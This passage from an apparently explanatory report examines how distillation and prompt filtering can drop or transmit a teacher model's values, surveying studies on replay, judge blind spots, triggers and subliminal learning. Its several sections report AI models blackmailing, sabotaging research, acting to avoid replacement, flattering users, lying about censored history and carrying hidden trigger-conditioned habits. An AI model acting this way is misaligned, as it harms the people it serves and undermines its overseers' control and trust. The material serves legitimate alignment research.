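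When a 12-billion-parameter model learned legal text, it forgot 43% less with this method than with a fixed 10% share of replay, for the same progress on the new material. The average score loss on general tests fell from 6.7 to 4.9 points. When the model learned German, the method most often replayed the categories of knowledge that the model would otherwise have forgotten most. The method's advantage on general tests was smaller for Qwen models, whose original training data the researchers had to approximate.

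### Agreed prompts as a source of replay

A developer who uses a gap filter has better replay material than most. The prompts the filter drops directly cover the shared behaviours, and the developer already has the student's original response to each one from calculating the gap. Replaying those responses would preserve the student's behaviour without teaching it the teacher's wording.

Sheikh's share of 6.25% would add about 126 agreed prompts to the 1,890 with a gap, increasing training by only 7%. If the added prompts were chosen at random, about 61 of them would be refusals. This is far less replay than in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which used an even mix of hard and easy instructions. The right share for values is unknown. A developer could start with 6.25% and use the rise in loss to decide which prompts need more replay. A rise may reflect a harmless change of wording, so the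 judge should score new responses to some of those prompts before the developer concludes that a value has eroded.

As with importance weights, both models will fail on some of the prompts where they agree, and replaying the student's responses to those prompts would reinforce its faults. The developer should replay only responses that the judge scored highly, although this will not remove faults that the judge does not detect.

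## What happens to behaviours that no training prompt brings out

Replaying prompts on which student and teacher already agree can protect a behaviour only if some prompt in the pool brings it out and the judge can recognize it. Otherwise, the developer either measures a gap of zero between student and teacher or has nothing to measure. A gap filter then treats the behaviour as shared, although nobody has checked whether it is.

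### Three ways a behaviour stays out of sight

The pool may have no suitable prompt. If it contains only chat, for example, neither model ever gets a chance to misuse a tool.

A behaviour may also appear only under a rare condition. Suppose a student gives harmful answers to 22% of prompts that ask for a reply in code, and only five of the pool's 10,000 prompts ask for one. The developer should expect about one gap among those five, with a 29% chance of finding none. Even if the filter selects one, the student gets a single example of the right behaviour among nearly 1,900 about other things.

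Or the pool may contain the right prompts while the judge scores something else, as when a judge of warmth overlooks a white lie.

These cases differ in how much the developer loses by filtering:

| Why the behaviour stays hidden | Measured gap | Would training on the full pool help? |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt in the pool brings it out | None | Only indirectly |
| It needs a rare condition | Usually zero | A little, if some prompts meet the condition |
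| The judge does not score it | Zero, or a gap about something else | Yes, if the teacher behaves well |

Filtering most directly harms behaviours that the judge doesn't score, because it drops prompts where the teacher's responses would have shown them. Adding back a random sample of the prompts on which teacher and student agreed restores some of those responses, regardless of how the judge scored them. But if no prompt in the original pool brings out a behaviour, the student can learn it only from prompts about something else.

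### How Claude learned restraint with tools

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem because nearly all their alignment data was chat without tools. Before blaming this gap for the models' blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the alignment training had accidentally encouraged it, or whether training for other skills had had a harmful side effect. In their account, a model without guidance for such situations falls back on habits from pre-training. It treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often goes.

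Several results fit this account. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because the name weakened the link to its alignment training. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Further reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's behaviour, which the researchers take as evidence that training did not cause the misbehaviour. But that run used only tasks that targeted harmlessness, so it does little to rule out misbehaviour as a side effect of training for other skills.

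The researchers then tried to repair the behaviour by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets. The results are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about values | About 29 million | About 3% |
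| More data of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Claude was given extra instructions while it wrote, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so that its responses would reason about values. These instructions were removed before training, so the student was trained only on the resulting behaviour.

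The advice data was quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, without tools. Yet training on this data matched the best result from test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. A value can therefore transfer even when no training prompt brings out the tested behaviour, since a student can learn restraint with tools from conversations in which it has no tools.

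The outcome depends heavily on the teacher's responses, since misbehaviour was still 19% when Claude did not rewrite them. Skipping a similar step, in which Claude improved the prompts, mattered far less. Misbehaviour was 2% without that step, and the difference could be due to chance.

This creates a risk for a developer who filters by gap. Suppose the student already writes advice like the unrewritten responses and the teacher writes advice like the rewritten ones. A judge that finds both acceptable would report no gap, so the filter would drop those prompts, and the student would lose examples that could have taught it restraint with tools. No one has run this comparison, but dropping agreed prompts may also harm behaviours that those prompts do not directly test.

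Kutasov and colleagues also found a simple way to widen a pool of training prompts. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing chat tasks for reinforcement learning, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Although no task required the tools, behaviour in the tests improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

### How far good behaviour carries over

The evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed, but most of it suggests that good behaviour in chat does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that comply fully with the rules in text may shift to high-risk behaviour once they have tools.

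A language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's method to Gemini 3 Flash. They fine-tuned the model on single exchanges where it gave advice on difficult situations, then tested it on long conversations and on tasks that used tools. It improved on all the alignment tests, though only mildly on some. Training on documents that described the desired traits was less dependable. The model often learned to list the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation, and the team spent weeks on versions that damaged its other abilities.

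OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result from training on documents. One copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in a dilemma, another trained on documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on reasoning tasks. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar dilemmas. But on most tests of realistic chat, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and on tests of agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

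The experiment does not contradict Anthropic's result with advice, because OpenAI's models never trained on conversations that showed the desired behaviour. But the experiment does make it risky to assume that good examples of any kind will make up for gaps in the prompt pool. The effect faded as the tests became less like the training documents.

A value can also fade during later training on something else. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model compassion for animals. The resulting advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. A developer who relies on a value from an earlier stage should therefore test it again after training on gaps, even if no prompt in the pool concerns it.

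### The same examples can teach different values

Even when training examples influence behaviour elsewhere, they may not determine which value the student learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained each of two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents explaining why an assistant might prefer certain cheeses. The reason was affordability for one copy and American origin for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

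The copies learned different values from these conversations. The first tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker effects, so the conversations strengthened whichever value the earlier documents had introduced.

If a developer used the first copy as the teacher and the second as the student, with a pool of questions about cheese, the two would give much the same answers. The filter would then drop nearly every prompt, even though the models have different values. Adding more cheese questions would not help. In active-learning terms, both values fit all the examples, so only a prompt from another domain could distinguish them.

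Li and colleagues also tested the method in a scenario where a model runs a company's email, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI should not put its own survival first, then fine-tuned them on short conversations without tools. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone, with written reasoning included, gave rates of 48% and 14%.

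The documents made the most difference when there were few conversations. With them, the first model reached a similar result with about one fortieth as many conversations. For the second model, the documents no longer helped at the largest scale, up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, because harmful actions were close to zero with or without them. A gap filter makes the training set smaller, so it may leave more of the outcome to whatever the student learned earlier, which is risky if the developer does not know what that was.

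Explaining the reasons for a rule also seemed to help. When Li and colleagues used documents that only stated five rules, the first Qwen model reinterpreted its rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later found much less benefit. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that stated the same five rules with different reasons or none, then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. The reasons made little difference to harmfulness or honesty. Even before these rewards, two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a test like the one about company email, and the third did so about as often.

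The reasons in that experiment were unusual, however. One constitution derived every other rule from loyalty to America. For example, the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. Reasons like this are a poor test of whether ordinary moral explanations help. The experiment still shows that a student can learn to state a reason for its choices without behaving better in situations its training did not cover.

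### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Some faults appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. Training only on such code can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. With the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. But a model trained on data that was only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to write its answers inside Python code.

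A gap filter run on ordinary questions would find almost nothing wrong with this student. Training on good responses to ordinary questions might not help either. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on flawed code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues.

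The teacher may have conditional habits as well, and whether the student picks them up depends on the channel. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to answer normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case they refused. The students then trained on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, or on the teachers' token probabilities for the same questions. With the trigger that passed on most readily, the students refused these shares of triggered prompts:

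| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students trained on text containing only number sequences also rarely refused, at rates between 0% and 2%. With the three other triggers, students trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary questions refused between 6.5% and 46% of the time, so 85.5% is the extreme case. Most of these results come from a single training run.

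This is probably because written text shows only what the teacher happened to say. Suppose the teacher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing each of the 3,000 ordinary questions. There is then a 74% chance that its answers contain no refusals, but its probabilities for every question would still reflect the slight tendency to refuse. The trigger that transferred best consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which also appear separately in ordinary questions. Those questions may have brought out a trace of the habit even without the full trigger.

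A gap filter uses the text channel, which gives some protection against a teacher's hidden faults but should also block its hidden virtues. If a teacher shows a certain kind of restraint only when it controls a company's email, and no prompt in the pool creates that situation, the student may learn nothing about that restraint from the teacher's text. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities might pass on more of the restraint, along with more of any hidden faults.

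Anthropic nevertheless taught restraint with tools through ordinary advice, probably because that behaviour shows up more widely than one tied to an arbitrary trigger. Such a trigger is unrelated to the rest of what a teacher writes. Respect for oversight, however, affects how a model advises a power company as well as how it handles its own tools, so a student can learn the value in one setting and apply it in another. Mansurov and colleagues similarly argue that a broad property changes a teacher's output in many places, whereas a conditional habit barely changes it when the condition is absent. A value with no prompts of its own is therefore more likely to transfer if it also shapes responses that the filter keeps.

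### Behaviour the judge does not score

A developer can write down a value and still not test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged such sycophancy, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. The results of those tests looked good, as did those of a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

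A gap filter that scored responses with those tests could have missed the sycophancy entirely. Scoring them by user approval might have been worse. If users prefer flattery, a flattering student outscores a frank teacher, so the gap is negative and the filter drops the prompts the student most needs to learn from.

A judge can also check the wrong thing. Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the similarly titled study of stated values) includes cases where a model refuses a request in words but carries it out with a tool. A judge that reads only the words would pass the model. In the trigger experiment, Mansurov and colleagues at first counted a refusal only if it contained the exact sentence they had taught the teacher. By that measure no student had learned the habit, because the students refused in their own words. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when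 they selected responses to test-like dilemmas with the model that normally scored Claude's training than when they used a judge instructed to check the action. They suspect that the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

Even a few consistent errors by a judge can have a large effect. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to teach a Llama model to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure. Of its 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. The model answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused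 questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

To check the cause, they took a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the same 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall rate of saying "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so an average would have hidden the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not help either, because the judges mostly rejected the same answers.

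This experiment rewarded answers instead of selecting prompts, so its figures do not apply directly to a gap filter, but the same kind of error could still do harm there. If a judge consistently misses one fault in answers to one kind of request, the filter will drop all the prompts that could have corrected that fault, while the totals look normal. Adding judges helps only if they miss different faults.

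### Searching for failures nobody suspects

A developer cannot find these behaviours by examining the gaps more closely. Someone has to supply a new prompt or judge the old ones differently. One option is to pay people to look for failures. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, did this for a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. They estimated that reviewers would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed. The calculation assumes that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier misses 5% of them:

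$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.05} = 20{,}000.$$

They instead invited people online to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Each confirmed error earned up to 50 cents, with more for errors about which the classifier had been confident. The comparison was a standard check in which reviewers looked at random pages from every level of confidence:

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages people submitted |
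|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors people found. These errors also formed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others accurately. That model did poorly on errors from the standard check, and a model trained on the standard check did poorly on the errors people found, so the two methods were evidently finding different kinds of failure.

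The payments needed several revisions. At first, people had to wait for a reviewer's verdict and could not tell how well they were doing. When they got immediate feedback, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some sent random pages. Attenberg and colleagues then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks.

A developer could pay people for prompts on which a student misbehaves even though it passes every similar prompt in the pool. The teacher would answer the new prompts, and the filter could then compare its answers with the student's. But people find only failures that they can imagine and recognize. Their success rate also doesn't measure how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because they are trying to cause it.

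### Prompts written from a list of values

A developer can work through a written list of values instead. For the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them. Claude listed the relevant principles, invented several types of prompt for each and wrote a scenario for every type. Google DeepMind's team used a similar process with a short list of traits. The team also looked at how a model answered each draft prompt without special instructions. If the answer was full of platitudes, they could revise the prompt to force closer attention to the details. This check directs effort towards prompts where a gap is likely.

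Such a list covers only the values someone has written down, and the model that writes the prompts may overlook the same situations as the model in training. The prompts can also be too uniform. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification even about "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped with problems caused by narrow prompts. A gap filter could make this failure more likely because it would drop simple questions, which the teacher and student answer equally well.

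Some faults cannot appear in a single exchange, so a pool of single prompts cannot bring them out, however many prompts it contains. For example, a model that changes its mind whenever the user objects will seem fine until the user objects. To find such faults, Google DeepMind's team had an auditor model try to provoke a violation of one trait over five turns, reconsidering its strategy before each turn.

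### Random audits

People can also read a random sample of the student's responses without using the judge's scoring criteria. This is the only one of these methods that estimates how common a failure is, and it does not require anyone to guess the failure in advance. Its weakness is rare behaviour. If a failure occurs in a fraction $r$ of responses, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ responses is $1-(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance, the reader needs

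$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses therefore requires reading about 3,000, and one that occurs once in 20,000 requires about 60,000.

The source of the sample matters as much as its size. An audit of the prompt pool can reveal behaviour that the judge does not score, but only in situations the pool contains. To find behaviour in other situations, the developer has to sample from actual use, which a new product may not have yet. The people who read the samples also need the authority to act on a vague concern. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to its measurements.

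A developer who finds a hidden failure should keep some of the prompts that reveal it out of training, preferably those least like the rest, to check whether the student has learned the value or only how to handle the training examples. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas similar to those in Anthropic's tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

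## Unintended traits the student picks up from the examples that are kept

A judge scores a response for one or two qualities, but if the response is kept, the student trains on all of it, including the teacher's tone, way of reasoning and habits in weighing one consideration against another. Some of these traits can change how the student behaves in situations unrelated to the prompt.

### Correct answers from two different teachers

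*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this with science questions. It used two teachers, both made by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. The teachers remained about equally good at science and about equally likely to refuse harmful requests, so a judge scoring either of these would have rated them about the same.

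Both teachers and the unmodified Qwen3-32B then answered thousands of questions. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 that every version had answered correctly, and trained three smaller models on each teacher's answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running some operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. For example, new delivery routes would halve delivery times but create a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The students avoided the harm in these shares of scenarios:

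| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The teacher's attitude made a difference of almost 28 points for the Qwen student. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two other random seeds, the differences were 19 and 23 points. The unmodified teacher also raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, although its answers were only about science.

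Part of the shift was a general increase in caution. In scenarios where only property was at risk, the Qwen student took the practical option 93.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. The students' refusal of plainly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's attitude, so the experiment shows only that one disposition transferred, not safety in general.

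As with Anthropic's advice data, the student picked up a value from prompts that never tested it. It can pick up a teacher's fault in the same way, and the disagreement gap used to select examples doesn't reveal it.

### Where the teachers chose different words

Tang and Yen looked for the part of the answers that carried the disposition. At each position in an answer, they gave both teachers the text so far and recorded each one's most likely next token. They called a token in the answer a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. About 2% of tokens qualified, or roughly 11 in a typical answer.

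Few of the divergence tokens had any obvious connection with safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. "Hold" was a divergence token in 39% of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. A person reading the answers would have had no reason to remove either word.

The researchers then trained new students without counting the loss on those positions. For comparison, they left out the same number of random positions where the teachers agreed. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers, in percentage points:

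| Student | Nothing left out | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the difference for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out tokens at random. Accuracy on new science questions hardly changed. These few tokens evidently carry much more than their share of the disposition, but the rest of the text carries some too.

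The method would be hard to use against an unsuspected trait. Tang and Yen could find the divergence tokens because they had two teachers that differed mainly in their attitude to harm. A developer with one teacher has no second teacher to compare it with, and would first have to guess which trait to look for.

Students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often when other models paraphrased the teachers' answers, in every combination of student and paraphrasing model. The tendency also passed through on-policy distillation, even though the teachers wrote none of the text, but the difference was smaller, at 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

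Direct preference optimization on general safety data after distillation raised harm avoidance but left a gap between the two teachers' students. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 31.0% to 39.3%, while the student of the unmodified teacher rose from 45.6% to 52.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses lowered the first student's harm avoidance to 3.5%.

### Dropping prompts and replacing responses

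A developer who knows of a fault in a teacher might delete the prompts most closely linked to it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in June 2026 on three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and blackmailed people in a contrived test.

The team fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the student blackmailed and doubted the date. Both traits largely disappeared when the team used the original Olmo responses, which came from two other models. The prompts were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference. The student's distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had answered them.

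The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For blackmail, these were 540 prompts in which a model's response involved role-play, and for date confusion, they were 734 prompts in which a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only the relevant group was enough to produce the trait, and using them for every prompt outside that group removed it. But when the team dropped the group entirely and kept Gemini's other responses, the trait hardly changed.

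A replication with open-weight models found the same pattern. Its teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmails in nearly every run of a similar test, and its student was Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from Nvidia. The student trained on Gemma's responses to 20,000 general prompts, of which 844 involved role-play:

| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (Nemotron before training) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
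| Gemma's responses without the role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| The same prompts, with another model's responses to the role-play | 8.7% |

The other model was a small Qwen chat model that blackmailed in only 2% of runs. Replacing about 4% of the responses removed most of the increase, while deleting them removed none of it. With all of Gemma's responses, the rate ranged from 21% to 31% across three training runs, so the half-point difference after deletion is well within the normal variation, but the 8.7% rate after replacement is well below that range.

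The replication also covered political censorship. It trained a small Llama base model on outputs from a Qwen model that often lied about subjects such as Tiananmen. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive for China. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with an honest model's answers lowered the figure to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

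### Omission and correction

Deleting an example removes only that example's effect on the student. If many other responses also move the student toward the trait, the student still acquires it. A good response to the same prompt moves the student away from the trait, so it can also offset some of the effect of the other responses.

A simplified calculation shows how much more replacing the role-play responses can help than deleting them. Suppose that each of the 844 role-play responses pushes the student towards blackmail by 5 units, and each of the other 19,156 responses by 1 unit. Deleting the role-play responses reduces the total push by 18%. Replacing them with clean responses to the same prompts reduces it by 72% if each clean response pushes the other way by 15 units. A clean response can have a large effect because the other data have made it unlikely for the student, and training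 changes a model most where its loss is high.

In practice, a trait need not grow in proportion to the teacher's share of the examples. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, but blackmail rose faster at first. Using Gemini's responses for fewer than 1% of the prompts could be enough to increase blackmail.

A gap filter only removes examples. If the teacher flatters people who share their writing and the student is frank with them, the filter drops those prompts, so the student never trains on the flattery. But the teacher's tendency to please may also affect its responses about candour or borderline requests, which the filter keeps. After training on those responses, the student may start flattering writers too, and no example in the selected data would counteract this.

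The developer can correct the omission with little extra data by putting these prompts back with the student's own frank responses, much like the replay of agreed prompts. If 200 prompts in the pool of 10,000 had a negative gap, the training set would grow from 1,890 examples to 2,090. No one appears to have tested this version. The published replacements came from a third model. The developer would also need a third model wherever the teacher and the student share the fault.

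Replacement can also help when there is no obvious group of prompts to target. None of the science questions in *Imprinting* concerned harm, so Tang and Yen replaced random shares of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's. With a quarter of the answers replaced, the Qwen student's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3%. With half replaced, it reached 47.4%, about the same as a student trained only on the unmodified teacher's answers, while Granite needed three quarters replaced.

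### Subliminal learning

Traits can transfer even through text with no apparent meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Misalignment transferred in the same way, through numbers and through correct mathematical reasoning that a filter had judged harmless. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data.

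In these experiments, traits passed to the student only when it started from the same base model as the teacher. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two share a starting point, a single small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher.

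A simple case shows why. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on input $x$ change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

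$$\eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta.$$

The dot product of this change with $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the two models start from unrelated weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference in their outputs and the argument fails.

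The result implies that no choice of prompts, including a gap filter's, can rule out this pull if the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student's own base model. The pull is also stronger on inputs where the two models' outputs differ more, which are probably more common among the prompts that a gap filter keeps. The same pull would help pass on the teacher's good traits.

The theorem covers a single step, and in practice the effect varies widely. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations, then trained a copy of the original model on the altered teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The Qwen teacher with the weakest refusals complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher.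 With Llama 2, a teacher that complied with 45% produced a student that complied with only 5%. The Llama student's compliance rose to 25% only when the teacher's reached 94%.

The training method also affects whether the student picks up hidden traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was typically absent when all the weights were trained, but that LoRA could make it strong. Adding more data also strengthened it. A developer who chooses LoRA to limit forgetting could therefore make the student more likely to pick up hidden traits.

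### Transfer between different models

Later work has weakened the condition that both models must share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment many thousands of times with small models whose starting weights, training data and architecture they could vary. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student:

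| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely have put more than about 4% of runs above every control, so the effect between different models is real, but it is usually tiny. The strongest cases among the Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. Training all of a small model's weights also produced some transfer, in contrast with Feng and colleagues' usual result.

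When each teacher's lists were replaced with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. The OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so much of the signal in their case must depend on the order of the numbers or on the prompts.

Ordinary language seems to transfer traits between model families better than number sequences do. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found strong transfer from number sequences in Qwen2.5 but almost none in Ministral, even though each teacher was the same model as its student. Tang and Yen used the same version of Ministral as a student, and its harm avoidance differed by 15 points after training on the science answers of two Qwen teachers. A model that learns almost nothing from number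 sequences may therefore still pick up a disposition from written answers.

### What carries the trait?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why deletion fails, and each would call for a different remedy.

The simplest explanation is that the remaining responses contain mild traces of the trait that the judge misses. Google DeepMind similarly suggests that Gemini blackmails partly because it tends to treat situations as role-play, and that this tendency appears in many responses that contain no blackmail. If so, a more sensitive judge might help, but only if it detects the right related tendency. In the open-weight replication, a Gemma model's distress passed to a Qwen student even after a filter had removed 1,011 of 20,000 responses. A stricter filter removed 1,988, but the student's average distress fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Most of the additional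 responses it removed were borderline cases, so any remaining traces must have been very faint.

The student may also infer a persona from the responses. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning may lead it to adopt whichever one best fits the responses. The student would then also acquire traits of that character that the responses never show. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a base model trained on responses from Claude Sonnet 4 called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written responses. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect.

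The persona need not involve a name. In the replication, removing every response that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as distressed. Google DeepMind also doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" explains its results, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes. A student might still infer a narrower persona, such as an assistant that likes to play roles. The developer would then need responses inconsistent with that persona, which would fit the finding that replacing responses worked.

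The remaining explanation is a hidden statistical signal like the one in the number lists. Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against this, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues weakened that argument by showing that different starting weights do not always prevent transfer. But the typical rise between different models in their number experiments was under three points, while blackmail in Nemotron rose by 21 points, so a purely statistical signal seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. If it did, reading the responses more carefully would not help, and the developer would have to change the teacher or test the student.

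More than one of these explanations could be right. Divergence tokens are consistent with both a statistical signal and small differences in reasoning, since a word like "how" may begin a slightly different line of thought. The disposition survives paraphrasing, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on exact wording.

### A signal in which prompts survive

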